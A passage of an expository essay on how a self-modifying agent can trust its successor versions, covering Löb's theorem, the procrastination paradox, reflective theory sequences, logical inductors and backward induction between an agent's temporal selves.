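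*Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) gives a short proof. Let D be the claim that there is an endless chain T0, T1, T2, ... of sound theories, each of which proves the next one sound. Add D to the basic theory and reason within the result:

1. T0 is sound, so it is consistent with the true claim that from T1 onward each theory proves the next one sound.
2. T0 also proves that T1 is sound. Together with the claim in step 1, this implies D, since the chain could just as well start at T1.
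3. T0 and that claim are consistent together, and between them they imply D. So the basic theory plus D is consistent.

The basic theory plus D has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so there is no such chain.

The number of successors has to be finite, but A0 does not have to fix it in advance. If A0 uses the combined axioms of R1, R2, R3 and so on, it can prove each of these theories sound. It can then give A1, for example, R1000, and after 1,000 more handovers the newest successor will use PA.

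The loss may matter little in practice. A proof that a valve is safe to open is unlikely to need the consistency of R1000, and a version with a weaker theory can still be faster and find proofs its predecessor would never have reached. But an agent that may have to replace itself indefinitely will run out of theories, and no version can approve a successor whose theory is as strong as its own.

A0 can fully certify A1 if A1 uses a weaker theory, so *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates Löb's theorem when it says that the theorem forbids full certification of a successor. The paper separately cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether each possible program modification is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) likewise concludes that a universal certifier of improvements is impossible. These limits apply to agents that must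 judge *every* possible modification. A0 could avoid them by rejecting any modification that comes without a proof, but Löb's theorem would still apply to a successor that acts on its own proofs in T.

### Do the usual logics of knowledge survive self-reference?

A0 can rely on what A1 *knows*, because logics of knowledge include the truth axiom. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, an unrefereed draft, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the standard logics lose this advantage once agents can reason about self-referring sentences.

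It considers three main systems, all of which include K and necessitation:

- *S4*, a logic of knowledge, adds the truth axiom and axiom 4.
- *S5*, also a logic of knowledge, adds the truth axiom and *negative introspection*, which means that an agent that does not know A knows that it does not. Axiom 4 follows from these two.
- *KD45*, a logic of belief, adds axiom D, axiom 4 and negative introspection for belief.

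S4, S5 and KD45 all contain K, 4 and necessitation, so adding the sentence ψ is enough to derive Löb's theorem. In S4 and S5, □A → A is an axiom for every A, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence, including contradictions. In KD45, axiom D implies that the agent does not believe 0 = 1. This is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by necessitation and Löb's theorem the agent does believe 0 = 1. Ahrenbach calls this a "crash" and concludes that these logics are unsuitable for humans or advanced artificial agents.

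Ahrenbach proposes to repair the standard logics of knowledge and belief by dropping axiom 4 and negative introspection. Knowledge keeps the truth axiom, belief keeps D, and an agent believes whatever it knows. Two new logics replace the dropped axioms with a limit on what an agent may believe. In the stronger logic, an agent believes A only if it does not *believe* that it fails to know A. In the weaker one, it believes A only if it does not *know* that it fails to know A.

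The argument depends on adding ψ, because the ordinary propositional versions of these logics contain no such sentence. All the axioms of S4, S5 and KD45 are true in a model with a single world that is accessible from itself, so the three logics are consistent. In this model □ψ has the same truth value as ψ. If A is false, ψ would therefore have to be equivalent to "if ψ, then A", which is impossible because that conditional is false when ψ is true and true when ψ is false.

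Arbital's *Provability logic* reports a theorem that guarantees a solution in GL for equations of this kind when the unknown sentence occurs only inside boxes. For ψ ↔ (□ψ → A), the solution is □A → A. In S5, by contrast, one would have to add ψ as an extra assumption, so Ahrenbach's result concerns S5 in an enriched language rather than textbook S5.

Ahrenbach anticipates this reply and answers that a logic without self-reference cannot describe human-like agents. Ahrenbach also notes that epistemic logicians already accept some self-reference when they define common knowledge, since "it is common knowledge that A" is equivalent to "A, and everyone knows that it is common knowledge that A". But this equivalence is harmless, because it holds in the one-world model if we read "it is common knowledge that A" simply as A. Unlike ψ, the sentence does not appear in the "if" part of a conditional,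 so it cannot reverse its own truth value. Accepting common knowledge therefore does not require accepting ψ.

The point about human-like agents is stronger, especially for a program that reasons about its successor's code in arithmetic, where the diagonal lemma does supply ψ. But for such a program, the proposed repair to the logic of knowledge fails. Richard Montague proved that the truth axiom and necessitation lead to a contradiction, even without axiom 4, once the language contains a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence". Ahrenbach's introduction gives the corresponding sentence about belief as an example of what reflective agents can consider. Both new logics keep the truth axiom and necessitation for knowledge, so although they avoid Löb's theorem, they become inconsistent once such a sentence about knowledge can be expressed.

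## Putting a task off forever, and weaker forms of trust

Löb's theorem implies that a theory is inconsistent if it proves that everything provable in it is true. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent using such a theory fails a simple task.

### The button that nobody presses

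A0 wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and A1 faces the same choice at the next step, then A2, and so on without end. Each version waits if it can prove in its theory T that a later version will press the button. Otherwise it presses the button itself.

Let En mean "An or a later version presses the button". A0 reasons as follows about A1:

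1. A1 either presses the button or waits.
2. If A1 presses it, E1 is true.
3. If A1 waits, then T proves E2, because A1 waits only if it has such a proof.
4. If T proves E2, then E2 is true.
5. If E2 is true, so is E1, because A2 and its successors all come after A1.
6. So E1 is true in either case.

Only line 4 uses self-trust. A0 has now proved that a later version will press the button, so it waits. Every other version can reason the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

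T is also inconsistent, as Löb's theorem implies. T can carry out the derivation for all versions at once, proving En for every n. It can also prove that it has these proofs, and therefore, by the versions' rule, that every version waits. So T proves both that someone presses the button and that nobody does.

Fallenstein and Soares formalise the paradox with agents that have a *fallback* action. An agent departs from its fallback only if a search program finds a proof that some other action is at least as good. Here the fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next version's action is worth. The next version will either press the button or take an action it has proved to be worth at least 1. With self-trust, the agent can conclude that waiting is also worth at least 1. But if every version waits, the definition only requires the value of waiting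 to equal itself, which is true of any number.

Without self-trust, the agent succeeds. Suppose that T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and that ZFC is consistent. Like PA, ZFC then cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out that every version will wait because of a faulty proof. A0 therefore has no proof of E1 and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

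This protection depends on having the right fallback. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* rewrites itself only after proving that this is better than carrying on as before. If it finds no proof, its fallback is to carry on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares argue that such a machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback, because it cannot rule out that a later version might use an inconsistency to approve any policy, including the best one.

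### Two solutions to one equation

Temporal logic helps to explain the mistake. The sentence "p is true now or at some later time" satisfies the equation

Z = p ∨ XZ

where X means "at the next step". A solution is a set Z of times such that a time belongs to Z if and only if p is true at that time or the next time belongs to Z.

Take an endless timeline 0, 1, 2, ... on which p is true only at time 2. Time 2 is in Z, and therefore so are times 1 and 0. From time 3 onward, the equation requires only that each time be in Z exactly when the next one is, so either all of these times are in Z or none are, which gives two solutions. The *least* solution is contained in every other solution, and the *greatest* contains every other.

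| When p is true | Least solution | Greatest solution |
|---|---|---|
| only at time 2 | times 0, 1 and 2 | all times |
| never | no times | all times |

The least solution matches "now or at some later time". To construct it, we start with the times at which p is true, then add the times one step earlier, two steps earlier, and so on. A time is included only if a finite number of steps leads from it to a time at which p is true. To construct the greatest solution, we start with all times and remove any that violate the equation. On an endless timeline we remove nothing, because every time has a next time that is still in the set.

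Now let p mean "the current version presses the button". The versions' reasoning shows that each of them either presses the button or hands over to a version for which the same is true. This is enough to put a time in the greatest solution, which contains every time even if no version ever presses the button, but the task requires the least solution.

A commenter on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a similar diagnosis, that the argument has an inductive step from each version to the next but no base case.

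The same reasoning is valid when the task is *never* to do something, such as open a valve. Let q mean "the valve is shut". "The valve is shut now and at all later times" satisfies Z = q ∧ XZ, and here the greatest solution is the right one. If each version keeps the valve shut and hands over to another that follows the same rule, the valve stays shut forever. Computer scientists call requirements of this kind *safety* properties, and requirements that something eventually happen *liveness* properties. A line of versions that violates a safety property does so at a particular step, whereas a line that puts off pressing the button forever never reaches a step at which it has definitely failed.

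### A last step, or a cost of waiting

A fixed last step removes the paradox. Suppose A3 is the last version and its program makes it press the button. Time 3 has no next time, so it belongs to Z only because A3 presses the button then. Times 2, 1 and 0 then belong to Z too, and the equation has a single solution. A0, A1 and A2 can prove from A3's program that A3 will press the button, without assuming that T is sound, so they wait and A3 presses it.

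The sequence of weaker and weaker theories R3, R2, R1 and PA has the same effect. If A3 and all later versions use PA, the first three versions can prove that some version will press the button, because each can prove that the next version's theory is sound. A3 has no such proof, so it presses the button.

A penalty for waiting also prevents the agent from putting the task off forever. Suppose pressing the button now is worth 1, and each step of delay halves that value. If every version waits, the value v of waiting must satisfy v = v/2, so v = 0. Whatever the later versions do, waiting is worth at most 1/2, so A0 presses the button now.

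The forum post reports Benja Fallenstein's more general suggestion to allow only utility functions on which sufficiently late actions make little difference. In the comments, the post's author doubts that we want this restriction. It implies that for some number of steps t, a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

Another commenter finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many ways of reasoning fail in them. One reply is that a person sees at once that the button has to be pressed now, so a formal theory without this conclusion doesn't capture how people reason. I think a better reply is that a finite agent may not know which step is its last. If A3 is the last version but expects to have successors, it can wait for the same reason as the others, and then nobody presses the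 button even in a finite world.

### Endless trust about safety

An agent that may replace itself indefinitely needs an infinite sequence of theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft on tiling agents contains such a sequence, T0, T1, T2, ..., in which each theory proves the next one sound. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound.

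Choosing the theories more cleverly would not help. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It states that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then the theories have only *nonstandard* models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

To see why in the button example, suppose each version An uses Tn. By the derivation above, with Tn's trust in Tn+1 at line 4, every version proves that a later one will press the button, so every version waits. Tn also proves, for each particular version, that the version has such a proof and therefore waits. So Tn proves that some version presses the button, but also that A0 does not, that A1 does not, and so on. In any model of Tn, the press must come at a step numbered higher than every ordinary natural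 number.

Fallenstein's own sequence consists of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is *consistent*. Consistency is enough to ensure that a theory proves no false claims of the form "for every number k, ψ(k)", where a computation can check ψ(k) for any given k. If Tn+1 proved a false claim of this form, ψ(k) would be false for some number k. Tn+1 would also prove that ψ(k) is false, by carrying out the computation, and so would be inconsistent. Since Tn proves that Tn+1 is consistent, it can also prove that any claim of this form that Tn+1 proves is true.

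An agent can approve an endless line of successors based on safety properties, such as Fallenstein and Soares's example that the AI does not destroy the world up to time k. But it cannot extend the same trust to the claim that someone will eventually press the button.

To use these theories for choosing actions, Fallenstein and Soares *discount* utility, giving later steps weights that add up to a finite total. An agent may then depart from its fallback if, for every pair of horizons, the new action's discounted utility up to the first horizon, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, is at least the fallback's discounted utility up to the second. If the utilities and weights are computable fractions, a computation can check each pair, so the whole condition has the required form. However, discounting makes rewards in the distant future count for very little, so the agent cannot have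 the original goal of getting the button pressed no matter when.

There may be little room for stronger trust. Roughly, a theory is *2-consistent* if every claim it proves of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, ..." is true. E1 has this form, since it amounts to "there is a later version such that, for every proof, it is not a proof that someone after that version will press the button". Łełyk and Walsh (2025) state in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent.

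### One theory with an unknown limit

The tiling draft also describes *parametric polymorphism*, a construction by Fallenstein that allows all versions to use the same theory. It adds to PA a constant K, which stands for an unspecified number, and the following axioms, one for each formula A:

If K > 0 and the theory proves A(K), then A(K − 1).

Each version has to prove that its action is safe for the next K steps, rather than forever. To approve A1, A0 considers two cases. If K = 0, A0 only has to check the present step. If K > 0, A1 will act only on a proof that its action is safe for K steps from its own time, and the axiom lets A0 conclude from this that the action is safe for K − 1 steps. Adding the present step gives K steps from A0's time. A1 can approve A2 in the same way, and no version needs a weaker theory than the one before.

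Löb's theorem does not interfere, because A0 trusts A1's conclusion only with K − 1 in place of K. The theory is also sound for every ordinary value of K. When K = 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If all theorems are true when K = n, then the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true when K = n + 1. So an action that passes the test is safe for any number of steps.

With the button, the goal becomes "someone presses the button within K steps". A0 cannot prove that waiting achieves this, because waiting would fail if K = 0, so it presses the button. K acts as an unknown deadline. The drawback is that A0 cannot approve even a harmless delay. Even if A0 knows that A3 is certain to press the button, it cannot wait unless it also assumes that K is at least 3.

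Weaver calls the constructions in the tiling draft clever but nonstandard. He proposes that each version must prove that its goal is assertible to an unspecified degree, but this does not rule out endless procrastination. His rule lets A0 activate A1 if A0 can prove that A1 will act in some way, and activating A2 counts as acting. The rule therefore lets A0 delegate the button to A1, A1 delegate it to A2, and so on.

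Weaver does prove that if the starting theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible to any ordinary finite degree. But the degrees in the agents' rule have no definite finite value, so this result does not help with the button, and the versions need a separate reason to stop delegating.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Paul Christiano and others tried to avoid the Löbian obstacle by replacing proof with probability. In their system, a function P assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P itself. If the probability of A lies strictly between two fractions, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence stating that it does. An agent with these beliefs knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system still runs into the procrastination paradox in almost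 the same form.

The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a closely related proof. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle. Let Bₙ be a program that outputs 1 if Aₙ or a later version presses the button. Aₙ must press the button if Bₙ₊₁ has a probability below 1 of outputting 1. Otherwise, Aₙ may press it or not.

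Every Bn has probability 1. If some Bn had a probability below 1, so would Bn+1, because Bn outputs 1 whenever Bn+1 does. An would then have to press the button, which would raise Bn's probability to 1, a contradiction. But if every Bn has probability 1, no version has to press the button. The oracle's answers remain consistent if all versions wait, even though they give probability 1 at every step to someone pressing the button. This is the greatest solution again, with Bn in place of Z.

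### What logical inductors believe about their later beliefs

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proves a form of self-trust that avoids Löb's theorem. Its agents do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. On each day n, such an agent gives every sentence A a probability Pn(A) and revises these probabilities as a theorem prover slowly lists more theorems.

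We can think of Pn(A) as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if its trades for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

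The most obvious way to express self-trust, a version of the reflection principle, fails for some self-referential sentences. The principle says that if today's version learned that a later version will give A a probability above p, it should itself give A a probability of at least about p. Let L be the sentence "the later version will give L a probability below p". If today's version learned that the later version will give L a probability above p, it should conclude that L is false and give it a probability near 0, but the principle requires at least about p. A logical inductor's probabilities for sentences like L converge to p, and it cannot predict exactly which side of p they will fall on.

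The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual weight. Let w be 0 if the later probability is at most p and 1 if it is at least p + δ, and let it rise in a straight line between them. Let f(n) be the later day, where f(n) > n and computing f(n) takes a time polynomial in f(n). Suppose An, pn and δn are sequences of sentences, probabilities and positive fractions that the agent can compute efficiently. (Here An is a sentence, not a version.) Then:

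Eₙ(1(An) × w) ≳ pn × Eₙ(w)

Eₙ is the expected value according to the beliefs of day n, and 1(An) is 1 if An is true and 0 if not. The weight w depends on the probability that the agent will give An on day f(n). The symbol ≳ means that if the left side is less than the right, the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The formula gives more weight to possibilities in which the later version is more clearly confident in the sentence. Averaging over the possibilities with these weights, today's version gives the sentence a probability of at least about p.

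Suppose p is 0.8, δ is 0.1, and today's version expects one of three later probabilities for A:

| Later probability of A | Chance of this case | Weight w | Chance that A is true in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The left side is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.36. The right side is 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.32, so the condition holds. If today's version gave A only a 50% chance of being true in the last two cases, the left side would be 0.20 and the condition would fail.

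This kind of trust covers conclusions that the later version reaches without proof, which no theory in the previous sections could endorse. But the theorem applies only to the same algorithm after it has run for longer, not to a successor with a different design. It also guarantees nothing about any particular day, since Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how soon the errors become small. They also acknowledge that a logical inductor is not a method for making decisions.

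Another of their theorems suggests a rule for the button. For any efficiently computable sequence of programs that never halt, and any computable function g, a logical inductor's probability on day n that the nth program will halt within g(n) steps converges to 0. Suppose each version waits only if it gives a probability of at least 0.9 to the claim that a simulation of its successors will reach a press within g(n) steps. If nobody ever pressed the button, this probability would converge to 0, and some version would press it after all. So someone does press the button, although the theorem does not establish how soon. The argument would fail if the rule used the probability that someone will press the button eventually, with no limit on steps, because a logical inductor's probability for a sentence converges to 0 only if its theory refutes the sentence.

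## Backward induction: later versions as other players

In the review example, A0's choice depends on p, the probability that A1 will write. To find p by backward induction, A0 treats A1 as another player in a game and works out what that player would do. A0 then makes its own choice based on p.

### The algorithm

Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, present backward induction as a short program. It applies to finite games in which the players take turns and know all earlier moves. The input is a tree with a payoff for each player at the end of every path. The program repeats these steps:

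1. Pick a choice point whose options all lead straight to an end of the tree.
2. Among these options, select one with the highest payoff for the player who chooses there, and record it as that player's choice.
3. Replace the choice point with an end that has the payoffs of the selected option.

The program stops when a single point is left. In the review example, it has to start with m1, where A1 prefers not to write. It records that choice and replaces m1 with an end worth 0 to A0. This means that A0, in effect, sets p to 0. At m0, A0 can get 5 by declining or 0 by accepting, so it declines.

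The program records a choice for every point, including m1, which A0's choice makes unreachable. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if, from every choice point onward, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. This excludes threats and promises that a player would have no reason to carry out. Apt and Simon prove that the possible results of the program are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria.

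Catonini and Penta (2024) point out in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* that backward induction is defined only for games with perfect information. It therefore does not cover a version that has forgotten what its predecessors chose.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

*Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) traces the formal study of agents with changing preferences to a 1956 article by the economist Robert Strotz. In Strotz's model, the weight of a future benefit depends on how far away it is, so the agent's preference between benefits at two dates can reverse as the dates approach. Strotz proposed that such an agent should choose the best plan among those its later versions will follow. He called this *consistent planning*, and philosophers call it *sophisticated choice*. A *naive* agent chooses the plan it likes best now and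 assumes that its later versions will carry it out.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares the two in an example about a report for work. The agent has to write the report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film at the cinema. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing rises from 3 to 5, then 8, then 13. The reward comes later and is always the same, so we can ignore it. Each version counts today's cost in full and halves all later costs.

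The table shows how the four versions, A0 to A3, see the cost of writing in each period:

| Version | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| A1 | past | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| A2 | past | past | 8 | 6.5 |
| A3 | past | past | past | 13 |

An agent without the bias compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report in period 1.

The naive agent looks for the lowest number in the current version's row. A0 finds 2.5 in period 2, so it goes to the cinema and expects A1 to write. A1 finds 4 in period 3 and leaves the report to A2. A2 prefers 6.5 to 8 and leaves it to A3, which has to write it and misses the best film.

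The sophisticated agent starts from the last period:

1. A3 has to write if nobody else has.
2. A2 would compare 8 now with 6.5 for leaving the report to A3, so it would wait.
3. A1 therefore knows that if it waits, the report will be written in period 4. It compares 5 now with 6.5, and writes.
4. A0 knows that A1 will write, and compares 3 now with 2.5. It waits.

The sophisticated agent writes the report in period 2. A1 would most like to leave it to A2, at a cost of 4, but A2 would not write it.

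Foresight can also make matters worse. In a second example, the agent has a coupon for one of the same four films, which are now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to it. Each version halves the value of later films. The agent without the bias waits for the last film. The naive agent also plans to wait, but when the third film is showing, it prefers 8 now to 6.5 later and uses the coupon. The sophisticated agent foresees this, so A1 would compare 5 now with half of 8 and choose the 5. A0 therefore compares 3 now with half of 5, and uses the coupon on the worst film.

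Every version would have been better off if the agent had waited until period 4, but A2 would not have waited. A0 would have had 6.5 instead of 3, and the later versions would have had a film to look forward to instead of none. Shefrin reports more generally that when the bias follows a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, there are plans that every version prefers to the consistent one.

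A sophisticated agent can even act earlier than an agent without the bias. In a third example, the agent has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The costs are 3, 8 and 13, and the reward, which comes later, is 12 for writing on Friday and 18 for writing on either other day. Without the bias, Saturday is best, with a net value of 10, compared with 9 on Friday and 5 on Sunday. But on Saturday the biased agent would put the paper off until Sunday. On Friday, it values writing that day at 6 − 3 = 3 and writing on Sunday at 9 − 6.5 = 2.5, so it writes on Friday to avoid delaying until Sunday.

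O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in their model the sophisticated agent never acts later than the naive one. Judged by the preferences of an agent without the bias, the sophisticated agent does at least as well as the naive one when costs are immediate, but may do worse when rewards are immediate.

People seem to be neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that some people pay for devices that restrict their later choices, which a naive agent would see no reason to do. They also point to people who keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lack today. Shefrin argues that a game between successive selves fits the evidence less well than a model with two simultaneous systems, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate. This is an objection to backward induction as a description of people, but it does not show that an agent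 able to predict its successors should ignore the prediction.

### The procedure as a formula

The economist Giacomo Bonanno added a prediction relation to branching time to mark which continuation a later version would choose. The solution of a game then becomes a prediction of how play would continue from every moment.

A simplified version needs one new operator, D, for "the prediction is that". The model assigns a predicted history to every moment. If the history predicted from m passes through m′, it must also be the history predicted from m′. Then:

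- DA is true at m if and only if A is true at m on the history predicted from m.

Let uᵢ ≥ r mean that the outcome of a history is worth at least r to Ai. On a finite tree, a prediction agrees with backward induction if and only if the following formula is true at every moment, for every version Ai and every number r:

(Ai chooses now ∧ ◇XD(uᵢ ≥ r)) → D(uᵢ ≥ r)

If Ai chooses now, and one of its options leads to a moment from which the predicted outcome is worth at least r to Ai, then the outcome predicted now is also worth at least r to Ai. Under this prediction, no version passes up an option that leads to an outcome it likes better.

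In the review example, the history predicted from m1 is *unwritten*. At m0, ◇(u₀ ≥ 10) is true, because the agent could accept and then write. But ◇XD(u₀ ≥ 10) is false, because the prediction is that A1 will not write if A0 accepts. ◇XD(u₀ ≥ 5) is true, because A0 can decline. The formula therefore requires the outcome predicted from m0 to be worth at least 5 to A0. Both *written* and *declined* meet this requirement, but *written* conflicts with the prediction at m1, so the outcome predicted from m0 is *declined*.

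The formula works because of game theory's *one deviation property*. As Apt and Simon state it, a set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every choice point, the player selects an option with the best outcome for itself, given that everyone follows these strategies afterwards.

D occurs on both sides of the arrow, so the formula sets a condition that D must satisfy rather than defining D directly, like the equation for "now or at some later time". Johan van Benthem and Amélie Gheerbrant defined backward induction in fixed-point logic, which has operators for the least and greatest solutions of such conditions. On a finite tree without ties, only one prediction satisfies the formula, because the last choosers' preferences fix the prediction at the last choice points, and the prediction there fixes the prediction at the points before them.

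### Common knowledge of rationality

On a longer tree, A0 needs to know both A1's preferences and what A1 expects A2 to do, which depends on what A1 knows about A2. In 1995 the game theorist Robert Aumann stated an assumption sufficient for backward induction.

In Aumann's model, each state of the world fixes every player's strategy, and each player knows its own strategy but may be unable to tell some states apart. As Apt and Simon present the definition, a player is rational if there is no choice point at which it *knows* that another strategy would give it a higher payoff from there on. The players' rationality is common knowledge if everyone knows that all players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Aumann proved that in this case, on a finite tree without relevant ties, the players follow the strategies that backward induction selects.

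The *centipede game* shows how the proof works and why many people distrust the result. Two players take turns to stop the game or continue, up to six times. To turn it into a problem for one agent, suppose that A0, A2 and A4 choose in the morning and share one set of preferences, while A1, A3 and A5 choose in the evening and share another. With Apt and Simon's payoffs, the outcomes are:

| Who stops | Value for morning versions | Value for evening versions |
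|---|---|---|
| A0 | 1 | 0 |
| A1 | 0 | 2 |
| A2 | 3 | 1 |
| A3 | 2 | 4 |
| A4 | 5 | 3 |
| A5 | 4 | 6 |
| nobody | 6 | 5 |

A5 gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so a rational A5 stops. A4 knows that A5 is rational, so it expects 4 from continuing and stops for 5. A3 knows that A4 is rational and that A4 knows A5 is rational, so it expects A4 to stop and stops first. The same reasoning applies back to A0, which stops immediately for 1, although all six versions would prefer nobody stopping to this outcome.

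The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected that Aumann's definition has players reason about choice points that they know nobody will reach. If A1 gets to choose, A0 has done something that A1 had ruled out, so A1 has to give up at least one of its beliefs. It may conclude that morning versions tend to continue, and so expect A2 to continue and A3 to stop. That outcome is worth 4 to A1, while stopping now is worth 2, so A1 continues. If A0 foresees this, it can expect 2 from continuing and only 1 from stopping, and the argument that A0 should stop immediately fails.

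Stalnaker constructed a model in which rationality is common knowledge but the players do not reach the backward-induction outcome. Joseph Halpern showed how this is compatible with Aumann's theorem by adding to Aumann's model a function that maps a state and a choice point to the nearest state where play reaches that point. Aumann judges A1's choice by what A1 knows in the actual state, where A0 stops, whereas Stalnaker judges it by what A1 would know in the nearest state where A0 continues. Rationality may no longer be common knowledge in that state.

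Stalnaker's test is more relevant to an agent deciding whether to continue, because A1 would choose using the beliefs it had after the surprise, not those it had before.

### When the surprising move was the agent's own

A player surprised by an opponent's move can attribute it to the opponent's confusion and still trust its own reasoning. A1 cannot do this as easily, because an earlier version of the same agent made the surprising choice. If A0 continued because of a flaw in its reasoning, A1 and A2 may have the same flaw.

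How much A0's move matters depends on how similar the versions are. Let q be the probability that A2 will continue, and suppose that A1 expects A3 to stop if it gets the chance. Continuing is worth 4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 3q to A1, and stopping is worth 2, so A1 should continue if q is above 1/3. If A2 will run the same program as A0 with the same preferences, A0's move is good evidence that A2 will continue. But if someone replaces the program before A2 chooses, A0's move may give A1 almost no evidence about A2.

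Backward induction treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, except that earlier choices determine which options remain. Bach and Heilmann (2009), in *Agent connectedness and backward induction*, argue that the independence assumption about beliefs is stronger than game theorists usually presume. They represent a player as a set of agents and measure the stability of the agents' choices during the game, which they call *agent connectedness*. Heilmann (2010), in *Rationality and time*, applies the idea to a person viewed as a series of connected temporal selves. The connections determine how players revise their beliefs, and Heilmann gives conditions under which the revised beliefs still support backward induction.

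A1 can learn about A2 from A0's move, just as it could learn about one machine from another that runs the same program. This requires no special bond between versions of one person, so A1 can do it even if it judges its versions' rationality as it would that of separate people, as Hedden recommends.

A1 may also remember *why* A0 continued, which an opponent could only guess. The value of q should stay low if A0 continued by pressing the wrong key, but should be higher if A0 expected all its successors to continue too. A version that has lost these memories has to judge by the move alone.

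A surprise matters less at the last choice, because no later choice depends on how it is explained. If A1 finds that A0 accepted the review after all, it may wonder whether A0 miscalculated or expected A1 to want to write. Either way, A1 only has to consult its own preferences, and it will not write if it still prefers not to.

The philosophers John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz question the usual argument's assumptions that players go on believing in one another's rationality whatever happens and that past irrationality never affects present choices. The second assumption is especially doubtful for versions of one agent, since a fault in A0 may well persist in A2. Broome and Rabinowicz replace both with the weaker assumption that the players start with a shared belief in one another's rationality and keep it as long as nobody moves irrationally.

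For the centipede, this is enough to show that A0 should stop:

1. Consider the last version that gets to choose if every earlier move is rational. Continuing cannot be rational for this version, or the next version would also get to choose after rational moves only. So it stops.
2. Suppose this version is not A0. Its predecessor has seen only rational moves, so it still believes that the others are rational and expects its successor to stop.
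3. In the centipede, each version prefers stopping now to having its successor stop. So it would be irrational for the predecessor to continue, which contradicts the supposition.
4. The last version to choose after rational moves only is therefore A0 itself, and it stops.

Stalnaker's objection does not apply to this argument, because it contains no claim about what happens after an irrational move. For the same reason, the argument offers no guidance to an A1 that does find itself with a choice. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes needs such guidance, and to get it the agent has to estimate something like q.

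### Ties between options

If a version has two equally good options, the algorithm can choose either. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, points out that a lone player can break a tie arbitrarily, but with several players the choice may matter a great deal to the others.

If A1 does not care whether it writes the review, backward induction has two solutions. In one, A1 would write it, so A0 accepts and gets 10. In the other, A1 would not write it, so A0 declines and gets 5. We cannot dismiss the problem by adding a tiny preference to A1's utilities, because the direction of that preference determines whether A0 gets 10 or 0 by accepting.

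A convention can remove the ambiguity. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that an agent indifferent between acting now and waiting will act now, so each type of agent in their model has exactly one solution. Megiddo suggests a *secondary preference* that applies only to ties. For example, a player might break a tie in another player's favor, but only if that other player has been equally considerate.

Such a rule can matter between versions. Suppose A0 loses nothing by leaving useful notes for A1, and A1 loses nothing by finishing A0's favourite project. If A1 will finish the project only when A0 has left the notes, A0 has a reason to leave them. Both versions are then better off than if they had broken their ties at random. But A1's choice now depends on what happened earlier, whereas in ordinary backward induction it depends only on what can still happen.

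Ties can even leave A0 without a best option. In the *ultimatum game*, the first player proposes to keep a share of some good, and the second either accepts the rest or rejects the proposal, leaving both with nothing. A second player who is offered nothing is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Apt and Simon allow only whole percentages and find two solutions. The first player asks for 100% if the second would accept that, and otherwise for 99%. If any fraction were allowed and the second player rejected an offer of nothing, the first player would have no best proposal, since it could always ask for slightly more. A0 could face the same problem if it had to share a resource with A1 to gain its cooperation. Shefrin notes that whether a consistent plan exists involves subtle points about indifference.

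### A line of versions without a last one

Backward induction starts from the last choice, so it can't be applied if every version has a successor. We can still check whether each version in a given pattern of choices does what is best by its own preferences, given correct beliefs about what its successors will do. A pattern that passes this check is stable, but it may still be a poor one.

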